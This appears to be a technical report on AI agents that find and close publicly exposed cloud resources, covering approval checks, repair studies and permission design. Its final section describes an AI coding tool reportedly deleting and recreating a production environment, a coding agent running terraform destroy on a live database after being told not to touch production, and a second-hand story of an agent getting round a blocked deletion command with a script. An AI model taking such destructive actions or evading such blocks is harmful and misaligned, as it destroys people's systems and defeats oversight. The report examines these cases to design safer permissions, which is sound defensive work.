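| Does a setting allow public access? | Yes | Yes, the gateway requires no authentication | Yes |
| Can a stranger reach it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is anything sensitive? | Yes, customer records | Depends on what the function can read or change | No, unless someone uploads the wrong file |
| Does anything depend on its being public? | Perhaps, if emails to customers link directly to invoices | Perhaps, if the shop's app calls it without logging in | Yes, the website |

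The first two rows are the same for all three resources, so the agent could not work out which ones to close from effective access alone, even if it calculated that access perfectly. Sola's agent would probably put all three under "the public exposure is real" if it considered only reachability.

The invoices bucket should be closed even if customers' links depend on it, because those links also expose other people's records. The agent should warn the billing team that the links will stop working, so the team can send invoices another way.

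The agent has to look at what the API's function does. An API that returns only product names and prices may be public for a good reason, while one that returns customers' orders needs authentication. The agent should be careful about testing this with live requests, since a request to an unfamiliar API could place an order or delete a record. If the shop's app sends no credentials, adding authentication will break the app until someone updates it.

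The agent could infer from the website's links that the company wants the files in the images bucket to be public. That inference is reasonable for product photos, but the retailer's site could also link to a spreadsheet that someone published by mistake. A link shows only that the website uses a file, so the agent would still need an approval record to know whether anyone with authority had agreed to publish it.

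## How can an agent check whether an exposure was approved?

To check an approval, an agent traces the open resource to the change that opened it, and then to a person who approved that change. It then compares what that person approved with what is open now. The evidence is usually spread across the cloud provider's audit log, the code repository and a ticket system.

### What change-control rules require

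The approval records an agent should expect to find depend on the company's own rules. One common model for these rules is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency, NIST. Its control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of configuration change need formal control. The organisation must review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with its security and privacy effects in mind, document the decision, and keep records for a period it chooses. Another control, CM-5, restricts who may make changes.

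A stricter version of CM-3 uses automation to block every change until the designated approvers have agreed. A stricter version of CM-5 requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. The catalogue dates from 2020, and NIST's minor release in August 2025 did not change either control's requirements.

An organisation that follows the catalogue may not need to approve every change. The U.S. Department of Education (2025), for example, applies CM-3 only to its moderate- and high-impact systems, but applies CM-5 to low-impact ones as well. On a low-impact system, an agent might therefore find rules about who can make changes but no formal approval of any particular change.

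Another control, CM-6, covers intended exposures. Under it, organisations must choose the most restrictive settings that still let them operate, and document and approve any deviation. If the retailer's standard is to keep buckets private, its public website-images bucket needs an approved exception.

### From the open resource to the approval

The agent can start with the audit log, such as AWS CloudTrail or Azure Activity Logs, which records configuration changes whether someone made them in the console, from a command line or through Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NSync, a research system that reads these logs to find changes made outside the infrastructure code. Most log entries are irrelevant. In the largest project used to test NSync, a log extract averaged about 3,700 events, of which about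 eight had changed anything. Events can also arrive out of order, so the last entry isn't necessarily the latest change.

NSync drops read-only calls and repeated attempts, then reduces each resource's history to its lasting result. An approval check can use the same filter but needs more of the history. If someone created a private bucket in March and made it public in June, NSync would keep only the creation, because it can look up the current settings later. The approval check needs the June event, including the time and the account name, both of which NSync treats as noise.

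The event that opened a resource may not include a reference to that resource. If someone turns off the account-wide block on public access, dozens of buckets with old public policies could open at once. The agent then has to check whether removing the block was approved, and an old approval of a bucket's policy wouldn't be enough.

The log entry also identifies the account that made the change. If the account belongs to an employee, the agent can ask that person, although the entry would look the same if an AI agent had made the change under the employee's account. If the account belongs to a deployment pipeline, the agent has to trace the run back to the code change that started it.

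Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages and their identifiers. The agent can use it to find the code that declares the bucket, then search the repository's history for the pull request that introduced the public setting. If someone created the bucket outside Terraform, the state file won't include it, and the agent can check only the log and the tickets.

Once the agent has the pull request, it checks who approved the request, whether that person had authority over the resource and did not write the request, and whether anyone added code after the approval. The approval should also predate the log event, since under CM-3 the decision comes before the change. A linked ticket may give the reason for the change and an end date.

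Finally, the agent compares the terms of the approval with the access the resource actually allows. The approval must cover that resource, the callers who can reach it, the kind of data it exposes and the current date. If a manager approved access from a partner's network but the live firewall admits every address, the approval is genuine but doesn't cover the exposure.

### When a search finds nothing

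Each of these steps relies on a tool returning the right answer. If the agent lacks permission to read the relevant tickets, its search may return an empty list, just as it would if no approval existed. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of silent failure in agents that compare live infrastructure with its code.

RIVA divides the work between two agents. A verifier agent chooses a property to check, such as whether a server is reachable, and a tool generation agent writes and runs a command that tests it. The verifier can't reach a conclusion until K different commands have tested the same property. With K set to 2, the system might ping the server and send it a message. The reasoning is that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

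Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in cloud applications. To simulate a broken tool, they made either the log reader or the metrics reader return empty text without an error. They compared RIVA with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and ran both on the model gpt-oss:120b.

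| System | All tools working | Log reader broken | Metrics reader broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring two checks raised the success rate considerably, though RIVA still failed about half the tasks. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain seen with working tools to dividing the work between agents. But the one-check version also had two agents and did no better than the single agent, so the second check probably matters more than they suggest. Oddly, RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones. They noticed a similar effect in the single agent on detection tasks, and think the agent turned to the metrics, which are shorter and easier to interpret, when the logs were empty.

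The zeros occurred because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three distinct ways to test the same property, so RIVA kept looking for another until it ran out of steps. An approval check could get stuck in the same way if a company keeps only one record of each decision.

Diagnosing faults is a different task from checking approvals, and an empty answer is easier to suspect than a plausible wrong one. Still, an agent can often check one source against another, such as a bucket's settings against the result of an anonymous request, or a ticket against the matching pull request. The sources have to be independent, since two searches that use the same expired login will both come back empty. The agent can also search for an approval that the company knows exists. If it can't find that one, it shouldn't draw any conclusion from the others it failed to find.

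### What each result warrants

An approval check can end in five ways:

| Result | Example | What it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and matching | A manager approved a public bucket for product photos, and it holds only those | Leave it open and save a link to the approval |
| Wider than approved | A manager approved access for one partner, but anyone can connect | Narrow access to what the manager approved |
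| Approval expired | A manager approved access until 30 June, and the resource is still open in October | Ask the owner to renew the approval or close the resource by a set date |
| Emergency change | An engineer opened a port during an outage | Find the incident, ask whether anyone still needs the port, and close it if not |
| No record | The agent's searches work but find no approval | Ask whoever made the change, and close the resource first if it exposes sensitive data |

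An agent can report an expired approval only if the company sets end dates for its approvals, which neither CM-3 nor CM-5 requires. If an approval has no end date, the agent can check whether the original reason still holds, for instance whether the partner's project has ended.

Emergency changes are easy to forget. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of an operator who opens a port for remote login during an incident and never closes it. CM-3 also covers unscheduled changes, so a company that follows it still needs a record of the emergency change, even if somebody writes it afterwards.

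The result for the retailer's invoices bucket is "no record". Because the bucket holds customer data, the agent should close it before asking the employee why they opened it. If the employee was dealing with an outage, the result becomes "emergency change", but the bucket should still be closed.

The API is harder to classify because it has a pull request, so the agent has to work out what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer approved an API for logged-in customers and the code left out the login, the exposure is wider than approved. If the pull request's description stated plainly that anyone could call the API, the exposure matches the approval. If the description didn't mention authentication, the agent can't tell what the reviewer meant to allow and should ask.

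The website-images bucket is approved, and its exposure matches that approval, as long as the retailer recorded its decision to make the bucket public. An archived warning in AWS's Access Analyzer is weaker evidence of approval than a ticket, because the person who archived it may not have had the authority to approve public access. If someone put a customer spreadsheet in the bucket by mistake, the exposure would be wider than approved.

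### How much weight a record deserves

An approval is evidence that people followed a process, but an approved resource can still be dangerous. The reviewer may have missed an important detail, or a developer may have added customers' orders to an API that returned only product names when it was approved. NIST's control CM-4 requires skilled staff to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change beforehand, but the agent may see only a name and a date, which don't show how careful the analysis was. The agent should therefore still warn the company if an approved resource exposes customer records.

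A missing record doesn't prove that the exposure was a mistake. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and found that engineers make valid changes outside the code when they respond to incidents, tune performance or debug a live system. Someone may have agreed to the change in a chat or a meeting. The company may have deleted the record, since CM-3 lets it choose how long to keep one, or its rules may never have required approval for that type of change.

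A missing approval record is stronger evidence that an exposure is accidental when the company keeps good records. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 exposures are accidental, and we assume here that none of those 40 has an approval. If the company has records for 90% of the 960 intended exposures, the other 96 lack one, so only 40 of the 136 unrecorded exposures (29%) are accidental. If it has records for 99% of them, the share rises to about 81%. A company with patchy records would do better to fill the gaps before it lets an agent close every unrecorded exposure.

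### Writing an unapproved exposure into the code

When the code and the live state differ, a company can restore the live state from the code or update the code to match. NSync always updates the code. It uses the log to work out which changes lasted, then edits the Terraform files. It previews the result with read-only tools because deploying an edit to test it could damage a live system. It also reviews its own edits and keeps notes from earlier successful runs.

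Yang and colleagues tested it on 372 cases in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. They based most of the changes on AWS's own maintenance scripts and wrote the others by hand. In 127 cases, they undid the change, so there was no lasting drift to write into the code. They counted an edit as correct if Terraform then found no difference between the code and the changed live state, apart from resources that Terraform had yet to start managing.

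NSync succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a general-purpose agent using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a single attempt, the rates were 80% and 49%. The single-attempt rate is more useful for a company that would run the tool once and merge the result. A newer model might do better. Most of NSync's remaining failures came from importing resources. In one case, it put a resource's name and identifier in the wrong order.

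These scores measure how accurately NSync copies a change into the code, not whether the change belongs there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a company should revert some changes, and leave identifying which ones to future work.

Two of the handwritten test cases for NSync remove authentication from an API in a live sports-scores project, so that anyone can call its notification service. NSync passes if it writes the removal into the code, and an agent that restored the authentication would fail. The general-purpose agent did what the tests count as this kind of mistake in some cases. It couldn't handle Terraform's long output and concluded that applying the existing code would fix the drift. Applying the existing code would have been the right repair for an unapproved exposure, and NIST lists restoring the established settings among the responses to an unauthorised change.

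Suppose the retailer ran such a tool before anyone noticed that the invoices bucket was public. The tool would find that the code declares the bucket private, and would open a pull request to make it public in the code too. If a busy reviewer merged it, Terraform would stop reporting drift. A later approval check would find a merged pull request that matched the live state, although nobody had decided to publish the invoices. The dates would reveal the problem, because the bucket was public before the pull request existed. An approval check should not accept a pull request that only copies the live state into the code.

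Always restoring the old code would also cause problems. Several of the AWS scripts in the test set reduce exposure, for example by removing firewall rules that admit every address. If an engineer ran one by hand and the company then applied its outdated code, Terraform would reopen the firewall, just as it can undo an agent's containment. One sensible rule would let a reconciliation tool propose code that narrows access but require an existing approval before it proposes code that widens access.

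### Agents that advise approvers

Some agents help people decide whether to approve a proposed change. One is the Change Review Agent in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. Microsoft's documentation describes the agent as being in public preview. An administrator who wants to run a script on employees' computers may have to submit it for approval, and can include the business reason. A different administrator must then approve it, according to Microsoft.

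Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* describes an agent that reviews requests involving PowerShell scripts on Windows only, so it doesn't cover cloud resources. The agent examines the script along with security data, the risk level of the identities involved and the history of similar requests. It then recommends approving the request, rejecting it or getting more information, and the administrator makes the final decision. An administrator has to start the agent by hand, and it reviews at most ten requests per run.

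A similar agent for cloud changes could warn a reviewer that a pull request removes an API's authentication, before the API becomes public. But its assessment couldn't replace an approval check. If it rated the website-images bucket as low-risk, the retailer still wouldn't know whether anyone had approved making it public.

If a reviewer accepts bad advice from one agent, a second agent may later find the approval and treat it as an independent human judgement. Microsoft's logs would be little help in spotting this, because they omit the details of recommendations, and removing the Change Review Agent deletes its suggestions. Administrators could use the approver note, where they can explain each decision, to record what the agent recommended and what they checked themselves.

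## How reliable are the corrections that agents write?

Once an agent has found that nobody approved an exposure, it has to close the resource, keep it closed and avoid breaking anything else. Most studies have tested only whether a language model can edit a configuration file so that a security scanner no longer reports a fault. Models often fail at this on the first attempt and do much better when they can see the scanner's results and try again.

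### Why the API needs two repairs

The retailer's API is public because the code that deploys it doesn't require authentication. Suppose an agent finds the API on Monday morning and turns on authentication directly in the cloud account. Strangers lose access within minutes. That afternoon, another team deploys an unrelated change from the same code, and the deployment removes the authentication. The API is now public again, but the agent's log still lists the repair as successful.

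Suppose an agent tries to close a publicly exposed API only by editing its code. It opens a pull request on Monday morning, a colleague merges it on Wednesday, and the pipeline deploys it on Thursday night. Strangers can call the API until the deployment, even though the code was corrected on Wednesday. If the API returns customers' orders, an attacker has more than three days to copy them.

The agent should therefore contain the API on Monday, open the pull request straight away, and ask other teams not to deploy from that code until someone has merged the correction. If the containment differs from the correction, someone also has to remove the containment after the deployment. For example, if the agent blocked all outside traffic with a firewall rule and the new code adds a login, the API is safe once the code is deployed, but customers can't use it until someone removes the rule.

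The code for the invoices bucket doesn't need a corrective pull request, because it already turns on Block Public Access. An employee turned the setting off by hand. A normal apply overwrites that manual change, as mazino2d explains in a Terraform guide. The agent could also turn the setting back on itself. Containment usually creates drift between the code and the live resource, but here it removes drift, so it is also the lasting repair.

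Applying the Terraform code can also reverse other manual changes to resources in the same code, and HashiCorp warns that bringing live resources back into line with the code may unintentionally destroy or recreate them. Turning the setting back on doesn't remove any public policy that the employee added to the bucket. If the code doesn't manage that policy, Terraform won't remove it either, so the agent should propose deleting it.

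### How often a correction removes the fault

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested repairs by three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The models worked on 70 faulty files, 50 written for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. Each file broke a different rule in Checkov, a scanner for infrastructure code. Every model tried to repair every file with each of three methods, for a total of 630 runs.

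The plain method gave the model the file and a general instruction to fix the security misconfiguration, without identifying it. The structured method also gave the model the rule, the affected resource and the line numbers, and required it to return the repaired file in JSON, a structured data format. The retry method began with the structured prompt. If the repair failed, the model received the scanner's results and could try again up to twice.

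Chauhan ran four checks on each repair:

1. Can Checkov still parse the file?
2. Has the flagged fault gone?
3. Does the file now break any rule that it didn't break before?
4. How many lines did the model change?

A repair passed if it met the first three conditions; the fourth was for information and did not affect the result. All the Terraform repairs could be parsed, so the table shows only the other results for the 50 Terraform files.

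| Model | Method | Flagged fault resolved | New fault introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| | Structured | 34% | 4% | 34% |
| | Retry | 92% | 2% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 44% | 0% | 44% |
| | Structured | 34% | 10% | 32% |
| | Retry | 76% | 8% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Plain | 52% | 12% | 50% |
| | Structured | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| | Retry | 74% | 6% | 70% |

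In one case, the scanner Checkov flagged a server template for unencrypted disks. Sonnet turned off the server's public address but left the disks unencrypted. A busy reviewer could easily approve this change because it looks like a security improvement. After seeing the scanner's results, Sonnet added the encryption.

The plain-prompt results understate what the models can do, because the models had to guess which fault Chauhan meant. Yet they did even worse when the structured prompt named the fault. Chauhan suggests that putting a whole file inside JSON makes formatting errors more likely, and that naming one resource makes the model overlook others with the same fault. The scoring may also have contributed, because Checkov's result covered the whole file. A model could fix the named resource and still fail because another one broke the same rule. Chauhan found two files where this affected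 the retry results.

Most of the benefit of retrying came from the first retry. Opus repaired 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and only one on its third. Across all 70 files, its retries took about 15 seconds on average and cost less than five cents per successful repair, so there is little reason to skip them. Retries occasionally did harm, though, as Sonnet failed with them on three files it had repaired with the plain prompt.

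The success rate rose most for public exposures, from 17% with the plain prompt to 94% with retries. But only six of the files contained a public exposure, so the 94% represents 17 successes in 18 runs. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time with every method. Maverick succeeded 45% of the time with the plain prompt and 100% with retries.

The retry scores probably overstate how well the models would do in real use. The models got feedback from the same scanner that then graded them, so the 92% mainly measures how well Opus can satisfy Checkov. The files came from Checkov's test suite and are short and self-contained, unlike much of a company's real code. The third check also compares only which rules fail, so it would miss a repair that opened a second public bucket in a file that already had one. However, newer models may do better than these three.

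### When another attempt does harm

Each retry can also break something that worked. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied 5,968 cases in which a model wrote Terraform code and then had up to five rounds to repair it. The study looked for security checks that passed before a round and failed after it. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both now old.

The share of correction rounds that broke something depends heavily on how breakage is counted. A loose count includes any round in which a check passed for at least one resource beforehand and failed for at least one afterwards. This happened in 24.8% of the 4,440 rounds that could be compared. A strict count requires the check to have had only passes before the round and only failures afterwards, which lowers the figure to 5.2%. Measured by case, the figures are 13.8% for the loose count and 3.3%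 for the strict count.

Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure and attribute most of the difference to the way Checkov reports files with several resources. The loose count is too high, since it includes a file where one bucket was encrypted, another wasn't, and nothing changed. But the strict count can miss exposures. If a repair makes one of ten buckets public, the check still passes for the other nine, so the strict count leaves out a bucket that could leak everything in it. The true rate is probably between the two.

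Large rewrites were riskier. Under the loose count, rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In 79% of the harmful rounds, the model restructured the file, typically adding or removing whole resources and losing security settings as it did so. An agent could therefore reject any correction that changes far more than the fault requires and ask the model for a smaller one.

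They recommend stopping after three rounds. The average pass rate was 83.1% after the third round, 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. These small differences may mean little, because some cases finished early and each round covered a different set of files, but the later rounds added almost nothing.

### What kinds of mistakes models make

Scanner results show that a repair failed but give little information about why. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, sorted the mistakes GPT-4o made when it wrote new Terraform code for 458 tasks. Only 27.1% of its answers were valid and met the task's requirements. GPT-4o is an old model and was writing from scratch, so that rate is weak evidence of how well current agents correct existing files. The types of mistake are more useful than the rate, because different checks catch different types.

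Terraform's own checks found 774 errors. In 65% of them, the model had written something invalid, most often an argument (a named setting) that the resource doesn't accept. Nekrasov and colleagues searched the change history of Terraform's AWS plugin to see whether the 326 unsupported arguments came from older versions, and found that 309 had apparently never existed. Another 26.5% of the errors were omissions, such as a missing name or a missing reference to a network. Conflicts and similar mistakes, such as declaring a resource twice, made up 7%, and syntax errors 1.5%.

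Terraform rejects code with such errors, so they mostly waste time. The 46 answers that Terraform accepted but that didn't meet the request are more worrying. For example, when asked for a serverless cluster of a message-streaming service, the model declared an ordinary one. A comparable mistake at the retailer would be to add authentication to the wrong part of the API, which would leave customers' orders public even though the code was valid.

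Giving the model structured information from Terraform's documentation raised the share of technically valid answers from 37.1% to 75.3%. It did less to reduce answers that were valid but unsuitable. An agent can use the documentation to check whether a setting exists, but not to find out which part of the API the retailer wanted to protect.

Newer models may still invent settings. Chauhan's Terraform repairs could all be parsed, but parsing usually doesn't catch a made-up argument. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) applied Terraform's stricter validation to 96 repairs from each of three older models. Between 4% and 9% failed, although some of the files may have had problems before the repair.

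### Letting ordinary software edit the file

Some of these mistakes happen because the model writes the file itself. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) describes a system in which the model specifies the change and ordinary software edits the file. The system handles Kubernetes configuration written in YAML, a text format in which indentation affects meaning.

The model produces a short record with the resource's type and name, the path to a field, the new value and a reason. It might specify, for instance, that the field `spec.replicas` of the `api-gateway` deployment should be 5, so that five copies run. The software then follows these steps:

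1. Find the file that declares the resource. Refuse if there is none, or if several match and no rule settles which to use.
2. Parse the file into a tree that records where each value starts and ends in the text.
3. Follow the path through the tree, finding items in lists by name instead of position.
4. Refuse if the field doesn't exist or holds anything other than a single value.
5. Replace the characters between the start and the end of the value, keeping the original style of quotation marks.

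The edit replaces only the value and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, including the comments, so a reviewer sees a change to one line.

Davineni compared this with having a model either rewrite the whole file or write a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add and where they go. Davineni ran each method five times on each of 83 changes, for 415 runs per method. The diff results below come from a follow-up test, in which Davineni applied the same 415 diffs with different tools.

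| Method | Correct | Wrong, with no error message | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software edits the named field | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 rewrites the file | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash rewrites the file | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 writes a diff, strict tool | 2.7% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Sonnet 5 writes a diff, tool that matches content | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 5 writes a diff, GNU patch with loose matching | 82.4% | 14.0% | 3.6% |

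The strict tool rejected most diffs because of wrong line numbers. GNU patch, a standard tool that can tolerate such errors, applied nearly all of them but put some in the wrong place. If two services had identical lines, it could change the setting of the wrong one. When used to fix an exposure, it might close a port on a healthy service and leave the dangerous one open, without reporting an error. The tool that matched content got fewer edits right than GNU patch, but it rejected the doubtful ones, which is safer for an agent working unattended.

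Sonnet failed ten times when rewriting the file, on six of the 83 changes, and it got each of those six right on other runs. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. In an early run, Sonnet scored only 2.4% because a limit on output length cut the rewritten files short.

The software's perfect score doesn't show that a model would name the right change. Davineni gave the software each change in structured form, while the models had to work from a description in English. Also, about 80 of the 83 changes were to a single file. In separate tests, the software correctly refused to make edits when the target was missing, ambiguous or unreadable, but it failed on YAML aliases, where a field refers to a value defined elsewhere in the file. Instead of refusing, it edited the definition and left a broken reference.

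For exposures, the software's main limitation is that it can only change values that already exist. Changing one value may be enough if the retailer's code sets the API's authentication to "none" and already declares a login service, but if there is no login service, the correction has to add one. Many repairs are additions, including the disk encryption in Chauhan's example. A company would also need a version of the software that can locate values in Terraform files, most of which aren't written in YAML.

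### Recipes that somebody has reviewed

A company can also generate corrections without a model. *Curated Cloud Remediation Generator* (Echo6Bravo, 2026) describes a tool that turns findings from Tenable, a security company, into corrections for a person to run. The tool, which the user Echo6Bravo contributed to Tenable's online exchange, contains ten handwritten recipes for AWS and ten for Azure, each linking one type of finding to one change. If a finding has no recipe, the tool reports it as unsupported.

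For each supported finding, the tool writes both a command script, which changes the live state, and Terraform code. It generates both from the same instruction, so the immediate and lasting repairs should agree. The tool has no access to the cloud account, and its AWS scripts stop if someone runs them in the wrong account. Only the recipes it classes as safest run by default, and five of the ten AWS recipes need a person to opt in.

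Writing corrections from recipes avoids invented settings and misplaced edits, as long as the recipes are right and up to date. The tool can compare its AWS recipes with current definitions from AWS and Terraform, but Echo6Bravo notes that this can't confirm that the cloud still behaves the same way. There are no published test results. The tool also doesn't account for accepted risks, so if the retailer's list of findings included the website-images bucket and a recipe covered it, the tool would write a script to close it.

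The retailer's API would get no correction unless somebody had written a recipe for it. A company could use recipes for common faults and a model for the rest. The model would then get the unusual cases, so it would probably make more mistakes than its average score on a general test suggests.

### Checks before and after deployment

None of these repair studies deployed a correction. Chauhan and Agyekum and Santos scanned files, Davineni compared files before and after the edit, and Alsaid and colleagues stopped at Terraform's preview. Their results therefore don't show how often a correction breaks a running service. A company needs to test that itself, with checks like these:

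| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rescan the edited code | The agent changed the wrong setting | The API now needs a login, but any customer can read everyone's orders |
| Preview the planned changes | A small edit would delete and recreate a database | The shop's app will stop working |
| Apply the company's policy rules | The correction also opens a firewall port | A harmful change that no rule covers |
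| Check dependencies | The shop's app calls the API without logging in | A partner's program that appears in neither the code nor recent logs |
| Deploy to a test environment | The API and the login service don't work together | Some customers use an old version of the app that nobody installed in the test environment |
| Retest from outside | The pipeline deployed to the wrong account, so the API is still open | Customers can't log in, if the test only tries anonymous access |

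Ideally, the rescan uses a different scanner from the one that guided the repair, so that the model can't pass just by meeting one tool's rules. Chauhan proposes combining several scanners in future work.

The preview is the last good chance to spot serious damage before anything changes, and HashiCorp recommends using it to look for data loss and downtime. But it needs a working setup. In Alsaid and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% of repairs removed the flagged fault, but only 39.6% produced a valid preview, partly because the test environment couldn't load everything the real-world files depended on. When the researchers added the missing pieces, they could compare previews with the originals for 45 of the 68 real-world repairs, up from 14. So a failed preview doesn't prove that the correction is bad, but the agent shouldn't go ahead without a valid one.

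Policy rules can also be wrong. Nekrasov and colleagues reviewed the 458 rule scripts in an existing benchmark and corrected 117 of them because they contained errors or rejected valid solutions. A rule that is too strict could make an agent keep rewriting a correction that was already good. A company can reduce this risk by testing each new rule on past changes that it knows were safe.

Adding authentication to the retailer's API is a secure change that can pass almost every check and still break something. The scanner reports no problems, the preview shows one changed setting, and the change violates no policy rule. After deployment, an anonymous request fails, as it should. But customers with an old version of the shop's app can't place orders, because that version never sends credentials. A person reviewing the pull request might know about the old app, but the agent shouldn't rely on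 that.

To catch this, the agent could place a test order from each supported version of the app before and after the change. If an order that used to work now fails, undoing the deployment would restore sales but also make the API public again. The retailer could instead keep the authentication and ask customers to update the app, or build a separate public route that accepts orders but can't return anyone's data.

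## What can go wrong when an agent can change live systems, and how can permissions limit it?

An agent's mistakes in a live system take effect at once, whereas a bad code edit breaks nothing until somebody merges and deploys it. Two recent incidents show how excessive permissions turn such a mistake into an outage. Both involved general coding agents, not remediation agents, and two cases can't show how often such agents fail.

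### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputes much of the report.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the account that four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so it had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the changes. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

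Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that no customer asked about the interruption. It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service.

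According to both accounts, Kiro was involved, the engineer could make a change they should not have been able to make, and AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that AWS didn't say who counts as a peer. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

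This disagreement hardly matters for permission design, because a narrower role would have helped in either case. The role was the whole cause if Amazon is right, and it allowed a bad decision to take effect if the newspaper's sources are right.

### A deleted course database

Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code destroyed the live systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. It took several steps:

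1. Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had changed laptops and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and started to create everything again. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across in an archive.
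4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because that was simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. He let it.

The command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers. The automated backups disappeared too, because they were tied to the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours later.

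In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told the agent not to touch production and was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He blames himself, not Claude. Fortune (2026) correctly traces the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", but that mistake led to the loss of a database only because the agent had credentials that let it delete one.

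The state file also changed the effect of `terraform destroy`, which would have removed some duplicates before the agent unpacked the archive but removed the whole platform afterwards. A filter that checks only the text of a command can't detect that difference. Grigorev gives another reason to distrust such filters. He saw a story on Twitter in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got around a blocked deletion command by writing a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but he seems right that giving an agent no access to production is safer than listing the commands it mustn't run there.

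### Why permission to close things is still dangerous

A remediation agent must be able to change some production systems to contain exposures. Allowing it to remove access but never grant any would have prevented both deletions, but it could still take a public website offline. For example, it could remove the firewall rule that lets shoppers reach the retailer's site. Restoring the rule is easier than recovering a deleted server, but the retailer loses orders until then.

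Cloud permissions don't always separate opening a resource from closing it, either. On AWS, adding and removing firewall rules require separate permissions, so an agent can be allowed only to remove them. But a single permission covers turning a bucket's Block Public Access on and off. The permission that lets an agent make a database private also lets it change the administrator's password, or set the backup period to zero, which deletes the automated backups. An agent with a role created to make databases private could therefore repeat part of Grigorev's accident.

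One solution is to put a small program that contains no model between the agent and the cloud account. The agent sends the program a request to block public access to a particular bucket. The program holds the broader permission but can perform only a few fixed operations, each of which narrows access. This resembles the prewritten scripts in AWS Config, except that an agent investigates first and chooses which script to run.

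### Separate roles for investigating and acting

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. The retailer could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What it allows | What it doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The agent | Read settings, logs and a small sample of files | Change anything |
| Containment | The agent, for 15 minutes and one resource | Ask the program to block a bucket, remove a firewall rule or make a database private | Delete or open anything, or call the cloud provider directly |
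| Code | The agent | Open a pull request | Merge it, or edit the files that define the agent's limits |
| Reversal | An engineer on call | Restore the settings that the program saved | Make any other change |

The agent spends most of its time in the investigation role, where a misreading doesn't change the live systems. Reading is still risky because the sample may contain customers' details. An agent that can read them and connect to any website could leak them, so the retailer should also restrict the agent's outgoing connections.

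The agent needs new credentials each time it closes an exposed resource. AWS can issue credentials that expire after 15 minutes and work on only one named resource. The expiry makes stolen credentials less useful, but it does little to stop a mistaken agent, which can cause an outage in seconds. The restriction to one resource is more important because it limits the damage in either case.

All these roles should belong to the agent, not to the employee who started it, because the employee may have far more access than the task requires, as in the Kiro case. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, Google Cloud's Michael Gerstenhaber argues that agents should have different permissions from people, partly because a company can run any number of them and they don't fear being fired. Giving the agent its own identity also helps with the approval checks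 described earlier, because the audit log then shows whether a person or an agent made a change.

The code role's weakness is that a deployment pipeline often has permission to change almost anything, so a merged edit can delete a database even if the agent that wrote it couldn't do so directly. Because the containment limits don't apply to changes made through the pipeline, the agent must not merge its own pull requests.

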